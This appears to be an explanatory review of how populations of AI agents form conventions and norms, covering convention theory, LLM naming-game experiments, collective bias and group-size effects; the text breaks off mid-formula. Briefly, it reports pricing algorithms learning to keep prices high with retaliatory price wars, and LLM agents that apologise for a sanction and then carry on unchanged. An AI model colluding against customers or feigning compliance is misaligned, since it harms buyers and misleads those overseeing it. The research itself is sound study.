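# Norm formation in populations of AI agents and the risk of norm manipulation

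## What a norm is and how to recognise one among AI agents

Norm formation in populations of AI agents happens when many interacting AI systems come to share conventions and rules that nobody programmed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects of its actions and adapts to the feedback. Most agents in recent experiments run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A population is any set of agents that interact, whether they are copies of one model or different models. Norm manipulation means deliberately changing which norm a population holds, by changing its members, what they observe or the rewards they get.

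Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) reported what may be a small example of a norm among AI agents. They put agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o into a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, a puzzle from economics in which a bar is pleasant only if it isn't too crowded. The researchers told the agents that the bar existed, but set no payoffs and did not tell them to want to go. The agents began using hashtags, which the researchers described as "an emergent norm that strengthens group cohesion", and some agents left the bar, apparently for the good of the group. Anagnou and Salge (2026) discuss this case warily in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. Whether the hashtags were a norm depends on what a norm is, a question that philosophers and social scientists studied long before it arose for AI agents.

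### Conventions and common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account in *Convention* (1969). He treated a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and one that sustains itself once people adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a simple example in which two people, A and B, want to meet for dinner. They like the two available restaurants equally and care only about ending up in the same one. Each cell of the payoff table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

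| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both go to Luigi's, a player who switches alone to Fabio's gets 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to move. The same is true if both go to Fabio's. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by switching alone. Both are strict equilibria, because a player who switches alone does worse. The mismatched outcomes are unstable, because either player would gain by switching.

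A and B each choose a restaurant based on where they expect the other to go, not on the food. If A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability *p*, then Luigi's is worth *p* to A on average and Fabio's is worth 1 − *p*, so A should pick Luigi's whenever *p* is above one half.

Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that everyone in a population conforms to and expects everyone else to conform to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity that everyone would have preferred in the same way if it had been in force. This last condition makes a convention arbitrary.

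Finally, all of it must be common knowledge, which requires more than everyone knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this while believing that nobody else does. Once one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

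Critics including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked this condition. In the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) grants that people may need something like it to pick an equilibrium. To keep an existing convention going, though, she thinks it is enough that each person expects the others to follow it. Her weaker requirement is more useful for AI agents, because an agent that remembers only its last few encounters can form an expectation about its next partner but has little basis for beliefs about what the whole population knows. In this looser sense, a convention is an arbitrary shared behaviour that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do.

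### Social norms and sanctions

Conventions need little enforcement because whoever breaks one usually loses by it. But people can often gain by breaking rules about sharing, keeping promises or doing a fair share of the work. These rules are social norms, which are shared behaviours that last because agents reward others for following them or punish others for breaking them. Such rewards and punishments are called sanctions.

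In Bicchieri's account, such a norm influences a person only if they know that the rule exists and applies to the situation. They must also prefer to follow it if enough other people follow it and enough others expect them to follow it too. For some people, that expectation is enough only if sanctions may back it up. Others accept it as reasonable and need no threat.

Her main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect.

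| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Self cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Self defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. If every player who cooperates also imposes a fine of 2 on a partner who defects (leaving aside for now what the player loses by imposing it), defecting against a cooperator brings 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Two defectors don't fine each other, so they still get 1 each.

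| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Self cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Self defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as it would with any fine above 1. The fine has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem much like the one about restaurants. Bicchieri's account is broader, because in it the wish to meet expectations they find legitimate can change people's preferences and produce the same kind of game even where nobody imposes a fine.

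Imposing the fine leaves the punisher worse off, so people who cooperate but never punish benefit from the order that punishers create without sharing the burden. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that others can exploit. One solution is a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed a model of this kind in 1992 and found that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, including a harmful one. Suppose that each person loses 5 points by obeying a rule and 6 points in punishment for breaking it, and that declining to punish a rule-breaker loses more points than punishing one. Everyone then does best by obeying and punishing, whether the rule requires people to share food or to wear an uncomfortable hat. In this model, accidents of history determine which behaviour a group ends up enforcing.

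Krasnow and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, consider it questionable to assume that real people punish non-punishers. They also point out that Boyd and Richerson had already found an equilibrium with substantial cooperation before adding this assumption. The doubt has less force for AI agents, because a designer can instruct them to punish those who let offenders off. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do so without instruction.

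### When similar training looks like a norm

Both accounts were made for people, who differ from one another and mostly learn each other's habits by living together. A population of AI agents may consist of a thousand copies of one model. If every copy is asked the same question, most will give much the same answer, even if the copies have never interacted. An observer would see near-perfect conformity even though the population has no norm.

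Westra and colleagues (2024) observe that if every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, that doesn't make drinking there a norm, because each animal would go there anyway. Anagnou and Salge call such cases environmental scaffolding, in which the surroundings produce the shared behaviour and no member of the group enforces it.

Shared training can also produce behaviour that looks like a social norm of agreeing with the group. Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing everyone else in the room do so. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, showed it a dialogue in which several earlier participants all gave the same wrong answer, and asked it to take its turn. In many cases the model switched to the wrong answer, more often when the majority was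 larger or when the model was less certain. The other participants were only lines of text, so they could not approve, object or respond in any way.

Anagnou and Salge trace the conformity to the human communities whose writing the model learned from. Those communities rewarded agreement and punished dissent, and the model reproduces the resulting pattern without the social pressure behind it. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity, and compare the model to children who pick up a custom by imitation after adults have stopped enforcing it. Unlike the model, those children still belong to the community that once maintained the custom, and that community could start enforcing it again.

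For a norm to exist among deployed AI agents, the agents themselves must react to each other in ways that keep the behaviour going. Training on human ratings doesn't meet this condition. Developers often use it after a model has learned from text, so that people reward some answers over others. Anagnou and Salge accept that this is social maintenance, but it takes place between the developers and the model, and the rewards end once the model is in use.

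Bito and colleagues (2026) had models vote in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer, after hearing other participants argue for the opposite option. Five of the six models conformed more when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. Other agents can influence a model that responds to what they may think of it, so an inherited habit of agreement could become a real norm once agents can reward and punish one another.

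The hashtags in the El Farol simulation are hard to classify. Takata and colleagues attributed them to cultural knowledge from the model's early training. The puzzle is also widely discussed in texts that such models learn from, so GPT-4o may have recognised it and responded accordingly. Shortening "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" in the prompt made no difference, but a model could still recognise the puzzle from its structure.

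### Three tests

Anagnou and Salge propose to settle such cases by experiment. They define a norm as a regularity in a community's behaviour that its members maintain socially and that is one of several the community could have reached. Social maintenance requires that agents can affect one another, that each has a stake, and that they can affect each other's stakes through reward or punishment. An agent has a stake if it changes its behaviour when something in particular is under threat, whether or not it has feelings or motives.

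Each part of the definition comes with a test:

1. **Regularity.** Measure how much agents differ in the behaviour of interest. If the variation does not shrink, there is nothing to explain.
2. **Social maintenance.** Take away the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes. If the behaviour disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it persists, find out whether the same community maintained it earlier, as people do with norms that they have since internalised. If the community never did, the behaviour is environmental scaffolding or an emulated regularity.
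3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times from similar starting conditions. A norm should settle differently in different runs. If it always ends in the same place, the structure of the interaction fixes the outcome, which Anagnou and Salge call social scaffolding.

Driving on one side of the road easily meets the criteria for a norm. Within a country, nearly everyone keeps to the same side. Their reason for doing so depends on other drivers, since anyone on the wrong side risks a collision and, as Bicchieri notes, blame. That reason would disappear if the roads were empty. Countries have settled on different sides because of historical precedent.

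High-frequency trading is a less obvious case. Trading firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5 (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015). The firms all keep getting faster, which is a regularity, and it is social because a firm without competitors would have no reason to pay for the speed. But it fails the third test, because every market with continuous trading produces a race towards the limit of current technology, and none settles at a slower pace. A firm that held back would lose to the first one that didn't, and no firm can punish another for being fast. Only a change in the market's rules, such as a switch to auctions at short fixed intervals, removes the race.

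Pricing algorithms, like the trading firms, compete for profit, but they can also sanction each other. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had algorithms that learn by trial and error set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to any undercutting with a temporary price war. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and the harm to customers is itself a safety problem. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the final prices varied with the history of each run, so there is a range of stable outcomes, whereas the speed race has only one. The evidence is weakest on the second test. Anagnou and Salge infer social maintenance from the price wars, but they do not report a run in which the algorithms lost the ability to retaliate and the high prices then collapsed.

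LLM agents can also pass the tests. Anagnou and Salge find a norm in the naming game, where randomly paired agents earn points for choosing the same name. The agents pass the third test only weakly, because the populations favour certain names.

The third test is stricter than anything in Lewis or Bicchieri, who require only that another outcome would be stable if people were in it. Anagnou and Salge also require that the population can reach that outcome from similar starting conditions, which excludes alternatives that would be stable but never arise on their own. This restriction suits a study of what emerges unaided, but it is a poor guide to manipulation, because an outsider might want to push a population into an outcome that it would never reach alone but would keep once there.

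### What other definitions leave out

Many researchers define norms by the psychology behind them. Some require an intrinsic motivation to follow and enforce rules. Others require shared intentionality, roughly the capacity to form aims and commitments together. Applied to AI, such a definition covers only norms that machines produce in the same way humans do, and Anagnou and Salge suspect that few such norms exist, if any. A researcher who used this definition and found no human-like capacity would report no norm, regardless of how the agents behaved towards each other.

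Still, Bicchieri has good arguments against defining norms by behaviour alone. She says a purely behavioural account can't tell a shared standard of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth. The second test handles that case, because people would keep brushing their teeth even if nobody else reacted. Her other cases are harder. When a norm forbids something, an observer may see nothing because nobody does it. She also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. The norm of returning favours affected what they did, though an observer would rarely have seen anyone return one. An experimenter who measured only how often agents repay favours would miss such a norm.

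The two camps differ less than they seem to, because Bicchieri doesn't require conscious thought. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which can be observed when circumstances change. Researchers often test for them in people by asking what they would do if, for example, everyone else started lying. With an LLM agent, an experimenter can edit the record of what other agents have done and see whether the agent still complies.

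Before LLMs, research on multi-agent systems defined norms more simply. A norm had emerged once a set share of the agents had adopted a behaviour, with the share ranging from 35 to 100 per cent across studies. This is easy to measure and useful for tracking how a behaviour spreads. It worked reasonably well because the researchers had built the agents, including the learning or punishment that spread the behaviour, so they already knew why it spread. With LLMs, nobody knows that in advance. A thousand copies of one model could meet even the 100 per cent threshold immediately, without ever having interacted.

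The three tests also need care in practice. In most experiments so far, researchers have supplied the stake by telling agents to maximise a score, so the results show that LLMs can sustain norms but are much weaker evidence of which norms they would form unprompted. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying logs from systems already in use with the channels of reward and punishment cut, and checking whether the behaviour survives. They also warn against taking agents at their word, because an LLM agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before.

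## How pairs of language models arrive at a shared convention

The naming game, in which Anagnou and Salge find a norm among LLM agents, models how a group with no leader or dictionary could come to call a thing by one name. Luc Steels introduced it in 1995, in work on artificial agents that build a shared vocabulary for space. In 2006, Andrea Baronchelli, Steels and colleagues reduced it to the minimal version that later studies build on.

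### The rules of the game

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, set out the minimal version. Each agent keeps a list of words for the same object, and all the lists start empty. The game then repeats these steps:

1. A program draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener.
2. The speaker says a word picked at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
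3. If the listener already has that word, the meeting succeeds, and both agents delete every other word from their lists.
4. If the listener lacks the word, the meeting fails, and the listener adds the word to its list.

An example with four agents shows how this can produce agreement, and how the winning word depends on who happens to meet whom. Suppose agent 1 invents "bol" and passes it to agent 2, while agent 3 invents "tiv" and passes it to agent 4. Agent 1 then says "bol" to agent 3, who adds it to its list beside "tiv". If agent 2 speaks to agent 3 next, "bol" succeeds, agent 3 deletes "tiv", and only agent 4 still uses "tiv". Two more meetings can convert agent 4 as well. But if agent 4 had spoken to agent 3 before agent 2 did, "tiv" would have succeeded and the group would again have split two against two.

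In larger groups the lists first grow, then begin to overlap, and finally shrink suddenly to a single shared word. The number of meetings this takes grows roughly as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of agents. A group four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent.

Damon Centola and Baronchelli tested a version of the game with people in 2015. Two players saw the same photograph of a face, each typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched. They then saw what their partner had typed, but nothing about the rest of the group. Groups in which any two players could be paired settled on a single name. Some players later said they had guessed during the game that their partner had changed.

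### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, May 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the game. Each group had 24 agents running on the same model, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. The team used four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic.

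In this version, which has no speaker or listener, the program draws two agents and each names a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Instead of a word list, each agent has a record of both agents' choices and the points from its last five interactions. The program reshuffles the ten letters for every agent at every turn, so a habit of picking the first letter listed can't produce agreement.

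If an agent's letter has probability *p* of matching its partner's, the agent earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average. Two agents choosing at random match one time in ten and each lose 35 points on average. Whatever the exact rewards, the best choice is the letter the partner is most likely to say.

The agents did not know that they belonged to a group. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and told each agent to maximise its own points. In fact, each agent's partner changed from round to round. Agents earned no points for group-wide agreement. The team quizzed the models on the rules and on their own records, and they usually answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Llama 2, however, was poor at counting its past choices. Agents still sometimes treated the partner as an opponent and gave up points to lower the partner's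 score.

At first, pairs seldom matched. For a while several letters were about equally common, and then one of them quickly took over. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about population round 15. A population round here is 24 interactions, so by then each agent had played about 30 times. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In extra tests, which the team ran only with Llama 3, groups of 200 agents agreed in a similar number of population rounds, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also agreed.

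### How unbiased agents become biased

Some letters won more often than would be expected if they were interchangeable, and the favourites differed from model to model. Sometimes individual preferences explain the result. Given the whole alphabet, individual Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly start with A, and their groups settle on A. But with the ten-letter pool, which left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference on the first move, and their groups still favoured certain letters. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, meaning that a population settles on one option more often than its members' individual preferences would suggest.

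To trace its source, they cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, and recorded which one a Llama 3.1 agent chose after each possible history. With no history, the agent picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. After one interaction, its choice depended almost entirely on the outcome of that interaction.

| First interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
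| Agent said Q, partner said M | 95.1% |
| Agent said M, partner said Q | 0.5% |
| Both said Q | 0.3% |
| Both said M | 99.0% |

An agent keeps a letter that worked and switches to its partner's letter after a failure. Averaged over the four histories, the chance of M is 48.7 per cent, which is still statistically even. This is expected because two agents that mismatch swap letters and two that match keep theirs, so the number of agents about to say M hardly changes. A group that remembered only one interaction and followed this rule exactly would never get closer to agreement.

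The bias appears at the third move, when agents have two past interactions to consider. Each row of the table below pairs a history with the same history after Q and M are swapped. If a model treated the letters alike, the numbers within each row would be equal.

| History (own letter/partner's letter) | Chance of M | Chance of Q after the mirror-image history |
|---|---|---|
| M/Q, then Q/M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
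| Q/Q, then Q/M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Q/M, then M/M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| M/M, then M/M | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has the advantage in every row, but agents that have failed twice account for nearly four fifths of the total tilt towards it. These agents copy their latest partner 85 per cent of the time if the partner said M, but only 45 per cent of the time if the partner said Q. Averaged across all rows, the chance that an agent says M is 56.3 per cent. M therefore turns up in more of the successful meetings, and because agents keep what succeeds, the tilt grows until everyone says M.

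All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents and all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M, although single Llama 3 agents had leaned very slightly towards Q on their first move. Llama 2 groups settled on M in 36 of 40 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so in 26 of 40, which is weak evidence of a collective bias in this two-letter test, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. The strength of the bias also varied between pairs of names. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs.

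The effect also appeared with random six-character strings in place of letters and with two differently worded prompts. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant didn't cause it either. The raw version of Llama 3.1 showed no preference between two random strings at first, but chose one of them 63 per cent of the time by its second move.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups as well as single models. That is good advice, but the word "collective" can mislead, because the asymmetry is a property of the individual model. The researchers found it by showing invented histories to a single agent. Interactions within the group generate the histories that bring out the bias and then amplify it. Testing all 1,024 possible five-interaction histories for two letters would give a developer the data needed to predict the bias, which a test of only the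 first move would miss.

Agents copy the partner's letter after a failure, which suggests that they respond to what they expect others to do. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, compared two textbook rules with the choices of agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under fictitious play, an agent assumes that partners will keep choosing as they have recently chosen, and picks the best reply. Under reinforcement learning, it repeats whatever has worked for it. If an agent says Q and its partner says M, an agent following fictitious play would switch to M, whereas one following reinforcement learning would only avoid Q, with no preference among the other nine letters. Fictitious play described the agents' choices well. Bicchieri thinks a convention needs only this kind of expectation, about the next partner and not the whole population, to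 keep going.

### Whether the models were recalling known experiments

The naming game has a large literature, and language models have probably been trained on much of it. Barrie and Törnberg argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (May 2025) that the agents might be reproducing results from their training data, an effect called data leakage.

Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code contains the deletion rule of the classic game. They argued that if agents drop their other names after a match, later matches on the same name are trivial. In June 2025, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the experiment, defended the rule as a standard part of the game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They added that holding on to a successful name can hinder wider agreement, because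 different pairs first succeed with different names.

The results for Q and M are a better defence. Agents that failed once and then matched still had the failure on record, and the model itself kept the winning letter at least 99.6 per cent of the time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's algorithm stores every interaction, successful or not, and deletes only the oldest. Their agents, each linked to three neighbours, still formed shared conventions, though more centralised or clustered networks tended to stay divided among several letters.

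The leakage objection is harder to dismiss. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a successful choice should be repeated. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, since a model could still recognise the structure. They would find a wholly new game more convincing, but researchers would also need to know how people behave in it.

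Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models had recognised a different game from the one they were in. When the team asked eight models whether they faced one opponent or a population, all 40 answers described a two-player game. A model that expects two players to "lock in" to their first success has not recalled how a population of strangers reaches agreement, because the group would stay divided if every pair locked in.

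They also argue that no published result indicates which letter should win. The preference for M emerges only after several moves and varies between models, which is hard to explain as memory of an experiment. A model repeating what it remembered also would not abandon a convention that works, yet groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreed on Q drifted to M without outside influence. The argument from another of the paper's experiments, in which a few stubborn agents overturned an established convention, is less persuasive, because a model that had learned from textbooks to copy its partner after a failure would also give way to stubborn partners.

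Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement alone can't distinguish recall from discovery, because both predict it. But the reply shows that recall cannot account for all the results. A model may well have learned from game theory texts to keep a choice that works and copy its partner's choice after a mismatch, but that rule doesn't determine which letter 24 agents will agree on. The letter still has to come from their meetings and from quirks in how the model reads its own history. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people do, and nobody concludes from this that the students aren't really coordinating.

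Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the dispute by rerunning the 24-agent game with twelve small open-weight models. Ten of the twelve formed conventions in most runs. Whether a model could name the game when asked did not predict how it behaved. However, a variant that rewarded mismatches did not reverse the result, even though agents seeking points should then have avoided agreement. This is evidence against reading the conventions purely as a response to incentives.

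In the same study, Bin Tareaf nearly mistook identical habits for a convention. Six models reached agreement at 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. In the five models whose records survived, all of the first 20 pairs matched, always on the first name in the list. The agents didn't need to influence one another because they all saw the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, the five models took between 75 and 129 interactions to agree. They still settled on the same name as before, so the agreement was still partly due to a shared preference for that name. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters from the start.

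### The experimenter supplied the reward

Even apart from leakage, the researchers' prompt gave the agents their goal and their reason for agreeing, so the experiment provides little evidence about which conventions LLM agents would form unprompted. Anagnou and Salge argue that the outcome follows largely from the payoffs, much as older formal models of convention predict. The agents did, however, extend agreement between pairs to a whole group that they did not know existed.

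Centola and Baronchelli paid their human players too, but Anagnou and Salge point out that researchers know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what LLM agents would treat as important. They give the example of an agent that buys supplies for a firm. Its instructions may be to get a good deal, while its training inclines it to be helpful even to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score, so nobody can use a payoff table to work out which conventions a thousand such agents would develop.

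Leaving out the points isn't enough. De Nobili and colleagues did so with three small models, but their program kept the deletion rule. The model playing the listener only answered yes or no when asked whether to add a word to its list, and after every yes, the program deleted all the listener's other words. Groups of 150 agents usually ended up with a single word, but the complaint about coded deletion applies in full here. The models also made mistakes that no classic agent would make. At the setting that made answers most random, the smallest version of Llama 3.1 at first said yes to about half of the words that weren't on its list, and each yes replaced its existing words with the new one.

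Anagnou and Salge propose comparing games that have explicit payoffs with vaguer instructions that leave the model to judge what matters. For example, a prompt might say that nobody will listen to an agent that says something inappropriate. If conventions formed under such a prompt, more of the motive would have come from the model's training than in a game with explicit payoffs.

### Newer models

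The four models in the original experiment date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Most of the newer work also uses weaker models. Bin Tareaf ran every model on a single consumer graphics card and makes no claim about frontier models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses choice probabilities that earlier researchers extracted from Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two other models of that generation. No published naming game appears to have used the leading models of 2026.

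Ashery and colleagues asked for the answer before the explanation and limited replies to six tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so their agents could not reason in writing before choosing. Many current models reason at length before they answer and might therefore behave differently. Bin Tareaf included one small model trained to do this, and it was the only one that took no longer to reach a convention when each agent saw the names in a different order. However, the name it settled on changed from A to E.

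Better models do not necessarily coordinate better. *DPBench* (2026) had groups of five agents compete for shared resources without communicating, a task in which they can deadlock, or block one another completely. When all five acted at the same time, groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs and groups of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 agents in 55 per cent. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13 per cent.

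## How group size and chance decide which convention wins

The original naming-game experiment used groups of 24 agents and a few of 200, because every move required a new response from a language model. Much of the same team then found a way around this limit in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), simulating populations from two agents to many thousands. Chance strongly influenced which convention won in small groups but had almost no effect in large ones.

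### Replacing the model with a table

This version of the game has two words, and an agent remembers its last five interactions. The agent and its partner can each say either word, so each interaction has four possible outcomes and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible records of five interactions. Adding the shorter records from early in the game, including the empty one, brings the total to 1,365. A list of 1,365 probabilities, one for each record, therefore describes how a model plays.

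To get the list, Flint and colleagues gave each model every possible record and converted its next-token scores for the two permitted words into probabilities. During a simulation, an agent looks up its current record in the list instead of running a language model, then picks a word at random with the listed probability.

The shortcut works only if the table matches what the model would do. In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table with live answers from Microsoft's Phi-4. They used a shorter memory with 64 full records and collected 1,000 live answers for each. Four of the 64 probabilities differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about three. Groups of live models also settled on each word about as often as the simulated groups did, although the team checked only three combinations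 of model and word pair.

The other three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and every population consisted of copies of a single model. The eleven word pairs came from a benchmark of social stereotypes: man/woman, husband/wife, he/she, her/his, straight/gay, old/young, Black/White, White/African, American/Mexican, short/tall and less/more. The words didn't describe anyone, and agents earned points only for matching, so a group that settled on "tall" was not expressing a view about height.

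### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues defined a model's individual preference as the choice it made with an empty record, and compared it with the results of 1,000 simulated groups of 24 agents. Llama and GPT-4o each produced examples of three different outcomes.

| Effect of interaction | Word pair | Single agent's first choice | Word that groups favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
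| Amplifies a preference | American/Mexican | Leans towards Mexican | Mexican |
| Creates a preference | White/African | Neutral | African |
| Reverses a preference | straight/gay | Leans towards straight | gay |

Older theory predicts that a group can exaggerate its members' bias but not create or reverse one. Simulations of the classic naming game, using agents with a fixed bias towards one word, showed the same pattern. Groups of language models can also create or reverse a bias, because each model's bias changes with its record of past interactions.

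A group can reverse the individual preference in the table because that preference is only one of 1,365 probabilities. It applies to an agent that has not yet met anybody, so each agent uses it only once. If the other 1,364 favor the opposite convention on balance, a group that plays for long enough will adopt it. As in the original experiment, the group's bias comes from how a single model responds to different histories.

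Those responses differ between models in ways that can't be predicted from an agent's first move. When the choice was between "her" and "his", all four models began with nearly the same preference, yet groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

### Why luck fades as groups grow

GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" start with no preference, and a very small group can easily settle on either word. The larger the group, the more often it settles on "African".

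| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

If 24 agents each choose one of two words at random for their first word, the share choosing a given word will typically differ from one half by about 10 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 agents. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by chance can therefore fill most agents' records within a few rounds, before any slight bias in the model's responses has much effect. A large group stays close to evenly split for longer, and the bias pushes thousands of interactions in the same direction.

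Flint and colleagues call the favoured word strong and the other weak. Beyond a certain group size, every simulated group that reached agreement chose the strong word. That threshold was two agents for Llama with the word pair short/tall, but about 10,000 for QwQ with Black/White. Size can also determine whether a group reverses its members' initial preference. Llama agents lean towards "straight" on their first move, and their groups turn towards "gay" only when they have at least six members, so a developer who tested groups of four would have missed the reversal.

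Greater size doesn't always bring agreement, though. Large Llama populations never settled on either word for old/young or less/more, although small ones could.

### The rate equation

To explain the results for large groups, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an infinitely large population, in which luck averages out completely. Physicists call this a mean-field approach. It tracks the share of agents holding each possible record:

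d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with record *k*, and the left-hand side is the rate at which that share changes. The first term on the right counts agents leaving record *k*, because every interaction gives an agent a new record. The second term counts agents arriving at record *k*, summed over every possible pair of records. A random meeting pairs an agent holding record *i* with a partner holding record *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the first agent ends up with record *k*. If an agent's new record is the same as its old one, its contributions to the two terms cancel.

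As a simplified example, suppose agents remember only one interaction, 60 per cent of all choices at some moment are "African", and 30 per cent of agents have a record in which both players said "African". Both players say "African", and so gain such a record, in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of interactions. The share of agents with this record therefore grows at a rate of 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06 per unit of time, where each agent has one interaction per unit on average.

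The population stops changing when arrivals balance departures for every record. Such a state is a fixed point. The two obvious ones are complete agreement on one word and complete agreement on the other, in which every agent's record contains that word ten times. (Strictly, this requires that a model with such a record never says anything else.)

A fixed point helps predict the outcome only if it is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For Llama with White/African, agreement on "African" is stable but agreement on "White" is not, so a few stray choices would be enough to start a drift away from "White". With GPT-4o, both are stable. A large GPT-4o population that began in agreement on "White" would stay there, but one that begins with empty records always ends up at "African", because it starts in that fixed point's basin of attraction, the set of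 starting points that lead to it.

The equation also explains why some Llama populations never agreed. With less/more, agreement on either word is unstable, so the population moves away from it and stays mixed.

### When agreement is a lottery

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) examines what happens when a model has no tilt towards any label. In his mathematical model, each agent holds a set of probabilities for the available labels. A speaker draws a label from its own probabilities, and the listener shifts its probabilities part of the way towards the label it hears. If a listener gives "dog" a 50 per cent chance and moves a fifth of the way, hearing "dog" once raises the chance to 60 per cent. The listener is then more likely to say "dog" to another agent, so a label drawn by chance can start to spread.

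Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene becomes universal in a population by luck rather than because it is useful. Drift happens only because agents say one word at a time. If speakers could pass on their full probabilities, a population that began evenly divided would stay that way.

He then added a slight tilt, *h*, to what speakers say. The chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

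1 / (1 + e^(−*mNh*/*α*))

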